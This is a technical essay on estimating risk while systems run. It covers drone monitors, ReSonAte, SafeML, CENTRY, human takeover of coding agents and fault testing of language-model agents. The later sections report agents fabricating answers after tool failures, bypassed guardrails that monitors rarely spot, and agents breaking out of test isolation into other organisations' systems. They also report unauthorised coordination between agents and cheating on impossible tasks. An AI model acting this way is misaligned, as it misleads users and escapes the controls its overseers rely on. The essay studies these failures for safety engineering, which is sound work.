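Suppose a monitor, a program that watches another component for signs of failure, checks the drone's camera once, just before the descent over the town. By then one camera in 1,000 has failed. The monitor raises an alarm for 90% of failed cameras and for 1% of working ones. Bayes' rule gives the probability that the camera has failed, given an alarm:

(0.001 × 0.9) / (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.083

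As before, a descent injures someone with probability 0.02 if the camera has failed and 5 × 10⁻⁷ if it works.

| Result of the check | Share of flights | Probability that the camera has failed | Expected injuries per million descents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet known | 100% | 0.1% | 20.5 |
| Alarm | 1.1% | 8.3% | 1,653 |
| No alarm | 98.9% | 0.01% | 2.5 |

An alarm multiplies the injury estimate by 80, even though 11 alarms in 12 are false. Updating the estimate identifies the 1.1% of flights that account for 88% of the risk, so the operator can send those drones home. Updating alone doesn't make anyone safer, because the updated estimates still average 20.5 over all flights.

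A second alarm would raise the probability of a failed camera to 89%, but only if the two checks err independently. If sun glare caused the first alarm, a check one second later would probably react to the same glare and add almost no information, but the operator's screen would still show 89%.

### Bow-tie diagrams and ReSonAte

Safety engineers often draw the routes to an accident as a bow-tie diagram. Threats are on the left, consequences are on the right, and in the middle is the "top event", when the system loses control of a hazard. Barriers on the left can prevent the top event, and those on the right can stop it from causing harm.

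Bow-tie diagrams are usually static. *ReSonAte* (2021) describes an early framework for recalculating risk during operation. The framework assigns a rate to each threat and a success probability to each barrier. Both can depend on the system's current state, including known component failures, conditions such as rain, and monitor outputs.

The main example is a simulated self-driving car. The threats are pedestrians crossing the road and other vehicles in the car's path, and the top event is approaching one of them too fast. The first barrier is a learned controller that steers and brakes using camera images. If it fails, an emergency braking system that relies on radar can still prevent a collision. For a given state *s*, the calculation is

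*f*(top event) = Σ *f*(threat *i*) × P(controller fails | threat *i*, *s*)

*f*(collision) = *f*(top event) × P(emergency braking fails | *s*)

where *f* is a frequency per minute. The second result is the hazard rate.

In an invented example, the car meets 1.5 obstructions a minute, the controller mishandles 10% of them, and emergency braking fails in 20% of those cases. The hazard rate is 1.5 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.03 collisions per minute. The controller mishandles 40% of obstructions when images are blurred, so if a monitor detects blurring, the rate rises to 0.12. If the radar then fails too, so emergency braking always fails, the rate rises to 0.60, which means a 45% chance of at least one collision in the next minute. When the state is uncertain, the framework averages the rates for the possible states, weighted by their probabilities.

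The researchers estimated the barrier probabilities from simulation. For the barrier against vehicles in the car's path, they ran 300 scenes in which such vehicles were the only threat and counted how often the top event followed. The controller's success depended on seven monitor readings. Six were yes-or-no checks for blur and blockage in three cameras. These six can combine in 64 ways, too many for 300 scenes to cover well, so the researchers estimated the effect of each reading separately and multiplied the effects together.

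Multiplying the effects of individual camera readings assumes that the readings are independent, but they may not be in rain. Suppose the controller succeeds 90% of the time overall and 60% of the time when a given camera is blurred. If all three cameras always blur together, the success rate when all three are blurred is still 60%. Multiplying the effects gives 0.9 × (0.6/0.9)³, or about 27%, because it counts the effect of the same rain three times.

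### ReSonAte's tests

The researchers compared the live estimates with the number of collisions in 608 simulated runs, which averaged 0.829 collisions per minute. They scored each estimate by its log likelihood, which is higher when the estimate gave more probability to what happened. The live estimate scored −709.8, and a fixed rate of 0.829 scored −740.7. On average, the live estimate gave the observed outcome of each run about 5% more probability than the fixed rate did. The gain is modest, but the comparison favored the fixed rate because the researchers calculated it from the same runs.

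An estimate is calibrated if the minutes for which it predicts one collision have one collision on average. *ReSonAte* reports that its estimates matched the actual collision rate fairly closely when they were below one collision per minute, but were too high above that. This might be partly because related readings were counted more than once, though the paper does not test this.

This car crashes often enough to provide plenty of data for checking calibration. If a car crashed only once in a million miles, its live estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten for years without anyone noticing, because there would be too few crashes to check it against. The paper acknowledges that its unbiased sampling of scenes would rarely produce an accident in a more refined system, and proposes guided sampling as future work.

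Calculating the risk took only 0.3 milliseconds, but the extra sensors and monitors lengthened each processing cycle from 0.024 to about 0.22 seconds. A car moving at 15 metres per second travels about three metres in the added time.

The second example is a simulated underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline and avoids obstacles. One of its thrusters drops to 60% efficiency after 45 seconds, and the estimated likelihood of a collision rises to 0.25. The vehicle then redistributes the work among its thrusters, and the estimate falls to 0.15. The estimate therefore reflects both the failure and the adaptation. However, the published result shows a single run, and the researchers were still checking the estimates against larger numbers of simulations.

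### When the monitor fails too

The underwater vehicle relies on a neural network to detect degradation in its thruster. If the network misses the degradation, the vehicle does not redistribute the work, and the need to do so stays hidden because the risk estimate does not rise either.

*ReSonAte* assumes that barriers share no failure modes. Rain that weakens both the cameras and the radar doesn't necessarily violate this assumption, because the state can include rain. A hidden fault in a power supply shared by both barriers would violate it and make the live estimate too low, as in the earlier examples of common causes.

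A monitor can also share a power supply with the component it checks. Suppose a fifth of the drone's camera failures come from a power fault that also disables the camera's monitor. The monitor then detects 72% of failures instead of 90%, and expected injuries on flights without an alarm rise from 2.5 to 6.2 per million descents. If the estimate ignored the shared fault, the operator would still see 2.5 on nearly every flight.

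Engineers can reduce this problem by giving the monitor its own power supply and having it send a regular signal, so that losing the signal counts as evidence of a fault. These measures do not help with failures the monitor cannot detect. For example, a camera that keeps sending its last good frame would pass a check for blur.

High scores on a test set give only limited reassurance. The image monitors in the driving example had F1 scores of 97% to 99%. The F1 score combines the share of faults that a monitor detects with the share of its alarms that are correct, and the second share rises as faults become more common in the test set. The drone's monitor would have an F1 score of 94% on a test set in which half of the cameras had failed, even though 11 in 12 of its alarms in service are false.

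### Unfamiliar images in a vehicle platoon

Learned components need a different kind of monitor because they can fail when nothing is broken. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) uses a method called SafeML, which checks whether an input resembles the model's training data. The paper applies SafeML to a simulated platoon in which automated vehicles follow a human-driven lead vehicle and a neural network reads the speed-limit signs.

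SafeML compares the pixel values in each new image with those in the training images of whatever sign the network thinks it sees. It does this separately for red, green and blue, using the Wasserstein distance, which is the least total movement needed to turn one distribution of values into another. It then draws repeated random samples to find out how often a distance at least that large would arise by chance. This share is the p-value. If the smallest of the three p-values is 0.01 or less, SafeML flags the image as unfamiliar. (One sentence in the paper instead requires all three to be that low, which contradicts the formula.)

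The flag then enters a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each variable has a table of probabilities that depends on the variables leading into it. Other variables include the vehicle's speed, the gap to the vehicle in front and the quality of the sensors. The network outputs a probability for each of six states, from "fully safe" to "critical ML failure". In the last state, the vehicle should stop relying on the sign reader and use a simpler form of cruise control.

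Without SafeML, "fully safe" could remain the most likely state after a sign was misread, at 42%, because the vehicle was driving below the misread limit. "Critical ML failure" had a probability of only 4%. SafeML's flag raised that to 54%, even though the speed, the gap and the sensor readings all looked normal. In one case, the sign reader had mistaken a dark, partly hidden 70 km/h sign for a 60 km/h one.

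The jump from 4% to 54% shows that the flag affects the network as intended. The jump is weak evidence about danger, because the paper defines the critical state as one in which perception seems unreliable, and it does not compare the probabilities with collisions or near misses. One result also looks wrong, because speeding should not make an unreliable sign reading less worrying. When the flag is on, the three most dangerous states have a combined probability of 88% if the vehicle is within the apparent speed limit, but 83% if it is speeding.

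The p-value cannot serve as the probability that the network has misread a sign, either. Suppose the network misreads 1% of signs, and SafeML flags 90% of the misread signs and 3% of the others. A flagged sign would then have a 23% chance of being misread. Arshadizadeh and colleagues could not estimate these rates from their experiment because they concentrated on images that the network had misread. They report two false alarms among eight flagged cases and mention that SafeML sometimes misses errors.

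The paper describes the fallback after a false alarm as non-disruptive, which is plausible for one vehicle that occasionally loses its sign reader. But at a false-alarm rate of 3%, a vehicle that passed 100 signs an hour would change mode needlessly about three times an hour, with other vehicles close behind it. The risk estimate should include these mode changes, just as it should include the drone's needless diversions.

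The network also receives less information than SafeML produces. P-values of 0.011 and 0.9 have the same effect because neither triggers the flag. Passing on the p-value would avoid this cut-off, but the network would then need a misreading rate for each level of p-value.

### CENTRY's latent risk states

All of these methods need monitors attached to particular components. An outside regulator, or a company using another firm's model, may see only the system's inputs and outputs. *CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) proposes a way to estimate risk from those alone.

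The risk model infers a latent state, a quantity that nobody can observe directly, for each of three sources of risk: datasets, hardware and models. "Hardware" here mainly means the computing power available to the system, so a high rating might reflect too much capability rather than the broken processor that a failure analysis would look for. A fourth latent state tracks rapid changes in the system's interactions with its surroundings. This is meant to keep a single odd exchange from looking like a lasting change in a component.

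CENTRY repeats four steps. It predicts the next interaction, then measures the surprise of the actual one as the negative logarithm of the probability it had assigned to it. It infers which latent states could explain what happened, then updates its model and its policy for intervening. Banerjee and Raju stress that surprise is different from risk, since an unexpected answer may be harmless and a harmful one may be routine.

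In one worked example, an AI assistant tells a clinician that a combination of two medicines needs "no special review or monitoring", but gives no sources. CENTRY had assigned a probability of 4% to a confident answer without sources, so the surprise is −ln 0.04, or 3.22, above the threshold of 2.5. The inferred dataset state has a normal distribution with a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.25. The dataset's risk rating is the probability that this state exceeds zero, which is 97.7%, compared with 1.1% for the hardware and 3.6% for the model. CENTRY therefore disables an unreliable source of documents and requires two approved sources to agree before the assistant gives a confident answer. It predicts that the dataset's rating will drop to about 2%.

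Banerjee and Raju assumed all of these numbers, including the effect of the intervention, and they state that nobody has yet tested the framework on large-scale systems or benchmark data. The 97.7% is precise but may have no calibrated meaning, because it is the probability that a latent variable is above zero, and nothing in the example connects zero to a number of harmed patients.

The paper also proves many theorems, but their assumptions are hard to satisfy. One theorem guarantees that all three component risks will stay within their limits over a fixed number of future steps, provided that CENTRY's estimates of the chance of a violation are accurate enough. If the permitted chance of any violation over 100 steps is 5%, dividing it equally among the three components and 100 steps allows each component a 1 in 6,000 chance of a violation at each step. The calibration error must be no larger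 than that. Showing that a violation rate is below 1 in 6,000 would take about 18,000 independent steps without a violation. But nobody could count the violations directly, because the component risks are latent.

Banerjee and Raju suggest a form of fault injection as a better first test. Testers would degrade the data, restrict the computing power or substitute a less robust model, then check whether the matching risk rating rises while the others stay stable. If the ratings could not identify these known faults, there would be little reason to trust the ratings in service.

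### Recent errors and human takeover

Recent errors can also be evidence of present risk. A coding agent that misunderstands a failed test may edit the wrong file, and the results of that edit may mislead it again. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, represent this with a Hawkes process, a model in which each event temporarily raises the rate of further events. In its simplest form, the rate is

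*λ*(*t*) = *μ* + Σ *α* e^(−*β*(*t* − *tₖ*))

where *μ* is the baseline rate, *tₖ* is the time of an earlier event, *α* is the increase that each event causes and *β* determines how quickly the increase fades. Suppose an agent makes 0.1 errors an hour at baseline, and each error adds 0.4, an effect that halves every 30 minutes. The rate is 0.5 just after an error and 0.2 an hour later, if there are no more errors.

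Yan and colleagues call these errors incidents, but many would count as failures in a risk estimate because an incident need not harm anyone. They distinguish false beliefs about a project from invalid actions, and either kind can make the other more likely. In one recorded session, an agent tried to open a script at the wrong location even though an earlier search had found the right one. It later reported that a setup step was missing, although it had already inspected code that contained the step.

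Yan and colleagues fitted models with and without error history to logs from coding agents to find out whether past errors help predict new ones. They tested the models on 78 other sessions, which contained 52 errors. Including the history improved the log likelihood for the timing of errors by 10.0 (90% interval 3.0 to 17.6), equivalent to about 21% more probability per error. History also improved predictions on a second dataset of 9,017 agent decisions, about 3% of which were failures. They describe both analyses as exploratory, partly because the error labels in the coding logs are provisional.

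Errors might cluster because one causes the next, or because some tasks are hard throughout. In either case, recent errors would help predict later ones. Checking the agent's work after an error could stop a chain of mistakes, but it would not make a hard task easier. The proposed control model assumes that checking weakens the effect of past errors, and the log data do not test this assumption.

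Few systems appear to use such an estimate to choose what to do next. In *State of the Art on Self-adaptive Systems*, Mahdavi Hezavehi (2025) finds that most self-adaptive systems choose between options by their expected benefit, and some also consider the drawbacks of changing, but their decisions have largely ignored estimated risk. The essay is background for a doctoral thesis, not a systematic review. It cites as an exception a general method that monitors how often obstacles to a system's goals occur and changes the countermeasures accordingly. That method was evaluated on ambulance dispatching. *ReSonAte* is another exception, in which vehicles can stop or surface when the estimated risk gets too high.

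Yan and colleagues trained a policy in simulation to decide when a person should take over from an agent, how carefully that person should check its work, and when to hand control back. The policy's score combined the quality of the project with the costs of supervision, switching and risk. When a person was in charge at the start, the policy scored −94.7, compared with −96.0 for leaving the person in charge throughout. An otherwise identical policy without the record of when errors occurred scored −97.2, which was worse than leaving the person in charge. The record did not improve the results of two other learning algorithms.

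The simulation also assumes that the supervisor learns of errors promptly. If nobody notices an error, the estimate in the earlier example stays at 0.1 an hour even though the true rate is 0.5, and the policy may return control to the agent at the worst time. The policy sets only the rate at which a switch occurs, so the handover is not an emergency stop. At a rate of four per hour, the average wait would be 15 minutes. Yan and colleagues accept that critical errors may need an immediate override.

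The best division of work depends heavily on the assumed strength of the chain reaction, meaning how much one error raises the risk of another. When the agent started in control, the trained policy gave the person control for 0.9% of the time at half the standard strength, 46% at the standard strength and 74% at one and a half times the standard strength. An operator would therefore need a good estimate of this strength before relying on such a policy to decide who should be in control.

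## Language-model agents whose tools and safeguards fail

A failure scenario for the drone gives the minute when the camera fails and the ground below the drone. A language-model agent works through a task in steps, so its failure scenario gives the step instead of the minute. If a customer-service agent loses its database connection while reading the refund policy, it can read the policy again. If the connection drops just after the agent has ordered a refund, the agent may not know whether the customer has been paid, and a second order could pay them twice.

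The counterpart of place is the part of the system where the fault occurs, such as a tool, a message from another agent, the agent's stored memory, or a safeguard like an output filter. In one possible scenario, the payment tool issues a refund at the last step but its confirmation never arrives, and the customer has already asked twice.

A fault is visible if it produces a signal that software can act on, such as an error code, and silent if it doesn't. For example, when a query returns only half of the matching rows in the usual format, the agent has no reason to look again. Suresh Babu and Agrawal (2026), in *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems*, make a similar distinction between outcomes, calling a failure silent when the system returns a wrong, unsupported or outdated result and nothing detects it. A visible fault can still lead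 to a silent failure if the agent receives an error message and makes up an answer anyway.

### When the test software does the retrying

Agents have scored well in some tests with visible faults. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on 165 GAIA questions, which call for web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning, and on 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Each call to a tool or other service had a 20% chance of a fault. Timeouts, server errors, rate limits and network errors made up 90% of the faults, and the rest produced incomplete, malformed or empty responses.

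Rabanser and colleagues divided each agent's accuracy with faults by its accuracy without them and capped the result at one. Most scores were close to one. In many cases, rewording the instructions lowered accuracy more than the faults did. The researchers find it counterintuitive that models can handle genuine technical failures but not a change of wording.

Part of the explanation lies in the test software. When a fault strikes, the software itself repeats the call up to three times, and it draws at random whether each attempt succeeds, with probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The agent sees a fault only if all three attempts fail:

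0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.021

About 2.1% of calls therefore still fail after the automatic retries. In a task with ten calls, the chance of at least one such failure is 1 − 0.979¹⁰, or about 19%. Without the retries it would be 89%. In the published code, the retries run without involving the model, although the paper describes them as the agent's own.

This keeps scores high even for agents that handle faults badly. An agent that gave up at the first error would still keep about 81% of its accuracy on ten-call tasks, so an agent that scored 0.9 would have lost roughly half of the tasks in which a fault reached it. Simply calling the tool again after a fault would succeed 98% of the time, because the new call faces the same 2.1% chance of failure. Silent faults are rare. Only one fault in 20 truncates the data, so about 1% of ten-call tasks would contain a truncated result.

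The results describe an agent combined with this retry software and these assumed chances of recovery. Many real systems also retry automatically, but the results would be a poor guide for an operator whose payment tool goes down for an hour at a time.

In *ReliabilityBench*, Gupta (2025) left agents to retry failed tool calls themselves. Gupta tested two older models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, on 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. The 1,280 runs compared ReAct agents, which alternate between reasoning and acting, with Reflexion agents, which also review their failures before trying again. Raising the fault level from 0 to 0.2, at which 17.5% of tool calls go wrong, reduced reliability by 7.5% for ReAct and 10.0% for Reflexion.

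Gupta concludes that ReAct, the simpler design, copes with faults better than Reflexion. ReAct agents recovered from 38 of 47 faults and Reflexion agents from 35 of 52, but chance could easily produce that difference. The evidence that rate limits do the most damage is weaker still. Agents passed 75 of 80 runs with rate limits only, 77 with mixed faults, 78 with incomplete responses only and 79 with timeouts only, so the claim depends on two or three runs. The 96.25% pass rate with mixed faults is also hard to reconcile with a drop of 7.5%, because the agents passed only 96.9% of runs without faults or rewording.

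A recovery method's measured success also depends on how many attempts it is allowed. Suresh Babu and Agrawal built recovery software that matches its response to the type of fault, for example by repairing a malformed request instead of sending it again. It completed 98.8% of 100 test tasks, compared with 94.5% for software that only retries. With just one recovery attempt allowed, the figures were 94.0% and 85.3%. Allowing many retries can therefore make a poor recovery method look better than it is. The main experiment used scripted tools and no live model, so these percentages describe the recovery software more than any agent.

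### Tools that fail and agents that make up answers

Success rates alone don't separate an agent that reports a problem from one that invents a result. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, checked four agents' final answers against known correct answers. The agents worked on 30 tasks with real files, databases and a local web server, and the researchers injected nine types of fault across 2,100 runs. They counted an answer as fabricated if it stated wrong or unsupported values as fact. In one case, an agent received half of the rows in a sales table and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of the correct $48,750.

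| Fault | Correct | Fabricated | No result stated | Share of stated answers that were fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% | 49% |
| Malformed output | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% | 23% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% | 70% |
| Login required | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% | 28% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% | 20% |
| Database locked | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% | 10% |

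The last column, calculated from the others, gives the chance that a stated answer is wrong, which is what someone who receives the answer needs to know. As Kaynar and colleagues stress, agents that are refused access outright usually report that the data are unavailable. But when agents did state an answer after a "permission denied" error, it was wrong 70% of the time, a higher share than after partial data.

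They also conclude that the type of fault matters more than the model, because it explains 6.1% of the variance in fabrication and the model explains 3.8%. Most of the variance therefore comes from other factors, and a different choice of four models could reverse the order. DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered about equally often, giving correct answers in 67.6% and 62.9% of runs, but DeepSeek-V4 fabricated an answer in 5.5% of runs and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 19.0%.

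Partial data are dangerous because agents tend to accept them at once. In 554 of the 609 runs in which partial or malformed data appeared, the agent repeated the call no more than once, and 27.8% of those runs ended in fabrication. The fabrication rate for partial data is probably higher than the table shows, because the fault had no effect in 84 of the 307 runs where it was triggered, for instance when the query had only one row to return.

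The test software also determines part of the result here. Timeouts, network errors and locked databases clear with probability 0.5 on each retry, but the agent has to decide to retry. Three retries would get past 87.5% of these faults. If real timeouts nearly always clear on the second attempt, the 60% success rate in the table is too low.

Kaynar and colleagues then added a monitor that combined a stronger language model with code that checks answers against the tools' outputs. Fabrication fell from 17.3% to 10.8% of runs, and correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%. The code rejects an answer if none of its main values appears in any output, and it recalculates totals from the rows the agent retrieved. These checks catch invented numbers, but they would pass the $32,000 total, because it is the correct sum of the rows the agent received. Catching that error requires information from outside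 the faulty response, such as a separate count of the rows in the table.

### Lost and damaged messages between agents

When a system divides a task among several agents, a fault can affect a message instead of a tool. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) injected faults into requests for action, the observations that come back, and the handover of evidence to an agent that checks it or makes the final decision. They ran more than 29,000 trials on 100 tasks, and 15,882 faults reached their intended target.

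The task failed after 80.2% of these faults, averaged across three ways of organising the agents. About 97% of the runs with faults failed when the agents worked in a chain or under a hierarchy, compared with 47% in a flat arrangement. An analyst who used 80.2% as the conditional probability of failure would greatly overestimate it for the flat arrangement and somewhat underestimate it for the other two.

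Almost all of the flat arrangement's advantage arises at the third stage, when a message carrying evidence never arrives. The flat arrangement then succeeds about 66 percentage points more often than the others. At the first two stages, the differences are under one point. On administrative tasks, the chain and the hierarchy never succeeded after losing the evidence, but they succeeded in 35% to 76% of runs after losing an observation. The flat arrangement does better when the final agent can get the same evidence by another route.

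For the same reason, the benefit disappears if one fault affects every route, just as a drone's second sensor doesn't help when the power supply it shares with the first fails. In matched runs, changing to the flat arrangement rescued 19% to 27% of the failures, while changing the language model rescued between 0.2% and 4.5%.

Of the 8,335 failures with complete detection records, 20.7% were silent, meaning that no immediate signal appeared. For messages that arrived with content missing, the share was 76.2%. The rest of the roughly 12,700 failures lack complete records, so the true overall share could be from 14% to 48%.

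### Repeating an action after a crash

The uncertain refund at the start of this section is an old problem in computing, and engineers have standard protections against it. One is an idempotency key, an identifier attached to a request so that the receiving system can detect a repeat and ignore it. Another is a ledger in which the agent's software records each action before and after carrying it out. A third is reconciliation, which means checking the receiving system after a crash to see whether the action took effect.

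Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, tested combinations of these protections in 7,513 trials on Windows and the same number on Linux. The actions were adding an alert, updating a ticket and changing the status of a case. When a crash was combined with a repeated request, software without the protections duplicated the action in 117 of 200 trials. Software with all the protections never did, which is consistent with a true rate of up to about 1.5%.

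The figure of 117 in 200 depends on when the tester makes the software crash. A single unprotected retry will repeat the action if the crash comes just after the action takes effect, but not if it comes before. A tester who placed every crash after the action would find many more repeats in the same software.

Software can also prevent repeated actions without fully recovering from a crash. When Xu switched off reconciliation but left the other protections on, no action happened twice, but in all 100 crashes after an action had taken effect, the software could not tell whether the action had gone through. If the action were a refund, the customer would not be paid twice, but someone would have to find out whether the customer had been paid at all.

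The full protection ran at about a seventh of the speed of the simplest version. It also does not mark an action as finished until it has stored evidence, so faults in writing that evidence left 75 of 100 trials unresolved. These drawbacks belong in the list of scenarios, as do the drone's needless diversions.

Xu replayed 96 recorded model responses instead of running a live model, so the results apply to the software around the agent. A live model might respond to an unclear result by writing a slightly different request. Because the key depends on the content of the request, the receiving system could treat the second version as new.

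### What a fault test can establish

Suppose a tester makes a booking tool report success without changing the flight, and the agent tells the customer that the flight has been changed. The final message is the same whether the agent ignored evidence that the change had failed or never had such evidence.

In *SSCBench*, He, Dong and colleagues (2026) provide a way to tell them apart. For each run, they identify the moment *T*_E when valid contrary evidence reaches the agent, such as a booking record that still shows the old flight, and the moment *T*_S when the agent first uses the disputed fact. A tester can conclude that the agent used the false information despite having the evidence only if *T*_E comes before *T*_S. The evidence must also be sufficient. For example, a list of a product's valid options does not show that an order is wrong until the agent knows which product the order refers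 to.

The researchers applied this to 1,191 runs with faults, using five agent configurations on retail and airline tasks. The agent relied on the false information in 44 runs where contrary evidence also appeared. The evidence came before the agent first used the information in 17 of these runs and afterwards in the other 27, so it would be wrong to describe those 27 as cases of ignoring available evidence.

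The order of events does not affect the conditional incident probability, because the customer misses the flight either way, but it does help a developer choose a remedy. Reading the booking back before replying could have helped in the 27 late cases, but in the other 17 the evidence was already available.

SSCBench includes only faults that the agent could have checked in time with its normal tools. In deployment, the agent has no second record against which to check some false results. Agents may well believe a larger share of these results, so an operator should not apply the benchmark's rate to them.

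### From a test result to a risk

All of these percentages are conditional on a fault. They correspond to *q* in the risk formula, and some do not fully measure even that, since a wrong answer is not yet an incident. In terms of R-BED's identity, they leave out how often the failure occurs in use and how much harm follows.

The ranking in the table above can reverse once fault frequency is taken into account. Suppose an agent makes ten tool calls per task, and 1% of calls time out while 0.01% return partial data. About 9.6% of tasks would then include a timeout and 0.1% would include partial data. At the fabrication rates that Kaynar and colleagues measured, 10,000 tasks would produce about 141 fabricated answers after timeouts and four after partial data. If one fabricated answer in 50 leads to a wrong charge, there would be about three incidents, nearly all from timeouts, which look like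 the milder fault in the table.

If automatic retries cleared 99% of the timeouts before the agent saw them, timeouts would cause only 1.5 fabricated answers per 10,000 tasks, and partial data would become the larger problem. An average over all the faults in an experiment, such as the overall fabrication rate of 17.3%, depends on which faults the researchers chose.

Few operators could fill in these frequencies from published data, because no long-running field record links agent failures to hours of work or tool calls (see the section on failure rates). Rabanser and colleagues argue that the problem is more basic, because general-purpose agents currently lack the definition of failure, distribution of tasks and fixed set of operating conditions that a classical failure rate needs. An agent that handles refunds for one airline is an easier case, because its operator can define a wrong payment,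 count the sessions and record every tool error, but the operator must restart the record whenever the model or a tool changes.

### Scoring a path of failures

Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk*, try to combine frequency, consequences and safeguards in one score. They describe a failure as a path through seven layers of a system, namely physical state, sensors, data, computing, actuators, environment and time. In their main example, a warehouse robot receives a corrupted sensor reading. The error corrupts the robot's data and delays its planning, the robot misses the deadline for stopping, and it moves when it should not. The score for a path is

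*R* = *F* × *Rᵢ* × *E* × *S* × *A* / *K*

where *F* is the frequency of the threat, *Rᵢ* measures how exposed the path is, *E* how feasible it is to exploit, *S* the severity of the final consequence and *A* how far the damage spreads. The framework assumes an attacker, so *F* is a frequency of attacks, not of worn-out parts. *K* measures the safeguards. It is the probability of a catastrophe without them, divided by the probability with them:

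*K* = *π*₀ / *π*₁

Both probabilities come from a Markov model. Over 0.75 seconds, the robot's probability of catastrophe is 0.506 with safeguards. *K* is 1.527, which implies a probability of 0.77 without safeguards. The score is 2,563,283. In 5,000 simulated runs with uncertain inputs, the mean score was 2,553,038 and the 95th percentile was 6,766,279.

These figures have no units. Karim and colleagues say the scores are not calibrated to money or physical loss and are suitable only for comparison. The simulated runs show how uncertainty about the inputs spreads through the formula. Nobody measured the inputs, so more runs would make the mean more stable but not more accurate.

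Comparing systems by their scores is also a problem, because *K* reflects only the proportional effect of the safeguards. Safeguards that cut the chance of catastrophe from 0.8 to 0.4 get the same *K* as safeguards that cut it from 0.0008 to 0.0004. The paper's second example, a banking agent that processes loan documents, has a probability of catastrophe of 0.223 with safeguards and about 0.30 without. The robot's published score is 2.7 times the banking agent's. An expected loss would multiply by the probability of catastrophe with safeguards instead of dividing by *K*, which would make the robot's figure 6.9 times the banking agent's. The 6.9 figure assumes that *E* does not already include part of that probability, which the definitions leave unclear.

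The framework also scores one path at a time and does not add the paths up, which would require paths that don't overlap.

### Safeguards as components

A safeguard is a component like any other, with its own ways of failing. Suppose an agent's developer relies on classifiers, models that screen requests and outputs and block the dangerous ones. If they are out of action for a share *u* of tasks, the probability of an incident per task is

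*R* = (1 − *u*) *q*_on + *u* *q*_off

Testers can estimate *q*_off by switching the classifiers off. The result is a conditional probability for the scenario in which the safeguard has failed. Treating it as a forecast for ordinary use would greatly overstate the risk, but testing with the classifiers on doesn't show what happens when they stop working.

*A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) describes an experiment called Missing Boundary. Across 1,800 runs, researchers varied the pressure on an agent to reach its goal, the strength of its constraints and its opportunity to cause an effect outside its permitted limits. Such effects appeared only when the constraints were weakened and the agent had an opportunity, so testing each condition alone would have missed them. They disappeared when the researchers restored the constraints.

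The share *u* depends on how quickly somebody notices that a safeguard has failed. Suppose a classifier fails once a year. If the operator notices within an hour, the classifier is out of action about 0.01% of the time. If nobody notices for a month, it is out of action about 8% of the time. If the probability of an incident per task is 0.1% when the classifier works and 10% when it doesn't (both figures are invented), the overall probability is about 0.1% in the first case and 0.9% in the second.

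A failed safeguard can be very hard to notice. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Agentic Executions Fail*, collected 275 execution records from five systems of agents. Most contained one of ten types of fault, including a bypassed guardrail that let through a request it should have blocked. They asked language models to identify the fault from the record. The best model named the right type in 24.8% of cases, and the models almost never identified the bypassed guardrail. Showing them a fault-free run of the same task did not solve the problem.

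Guardrail failures are hard to detect from logs because a guardrail that wrongly allows a request leaves the same entry as one that rightly allows a harmless request. An operator could send known bad requests at regular intervals and check that the guardrail blocks them. With one check a day, a complete failure would last half a day on average before discovery. A guardrail that fails only on certain requests could still pass every check.

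Isolation is also a safeguard, meant to keep an agent inside its test environment or permitted systems. Bouke reports that between May and September 2026, leading AI developers disclosed several cases in which isolation failed. In one, agents in internal testing built their own message board and broke into another organisation's live systems. In others, models reached real companies that the test environment should have blocked, or a government statistics portal. Reports of such events variously cite a misconfigured test environment, an impossible task or an agent that kept trying.

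Bouke separates the agent's part from the environment's. The probability that an attempt has an effect outside the permitted limits is

*e* = *a* × *b*

where *a* is the probability that the agent tries something outside those limits, and *b* is the probability that the environment lets it succeed. Suppose an agent does so on 2% of its attempts and makes 20 attempts at a task. If isolation stops all but one in 1,000, the chance of an outside effect is about 0.04% per task. If a configuration error lets everything through, it is 33%, with exactly the same agent.

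In Bouke's audit of 22 incident reports from January 2025 to September 2026, the environment allowed the outside effect in 20. This 91% can't be taken as the rate at which isolation fails, because attempts that the environment blocks are much less likely to become reported incidents. Estimating *b* would require a count of all attempts, including the blocked ones.

Evaluations could supply that count, but most don't. Bouke also examined 102 evaluations and found none that recorded everything needed to estimate the whole process. Most recorded whether an agent broke its limits or the task's specification, but only 26 treated a safe stop as a separate outcome. Yet the option to stop can make a large difference. In one benchmark with impossible tasks, giving the agent a way to abort reduced cheating from 54% to 9%.

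A broken tool can turn a solvable task into an impossible one, which also connects the tool failures earlier in this section to isolation. Bouke calculates from developers' figures that unauthorised coordination between agents was about 47 times as common on tasks they never solved as on tasks they solved. Part of this difference may simply reflect the longer time that agents spend on tasks they can't finish. Even so, a tool failure might raise *a* as well as the chance of a wrong answer, and a fault test that records only task success would miss any rise in *a*.

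A test with the classifiers off needs particular care for the same reason. The tester has deliberately set *u* to one, so isolation may be the only barrier left between the agent and other people's systems. An error in configuring the isolation would also affect every run in that environment.

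## Testing the estimates, and what a list of failures leaves out

The estimate of 4.22 × 10⁻⁶ injuries per drone flight combines the camera's failure rate, the probability of injury after a failure and the injury rate when nothing fails. Errors in these numbers can cancel out. If the camera failed twice as often as predicted but each failure were half as likely to cause an injury, the total would look right until the operator changed the camera or the route. Comparing each number with observations separately avoids this problem.

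### Failures, outcomes and incidents

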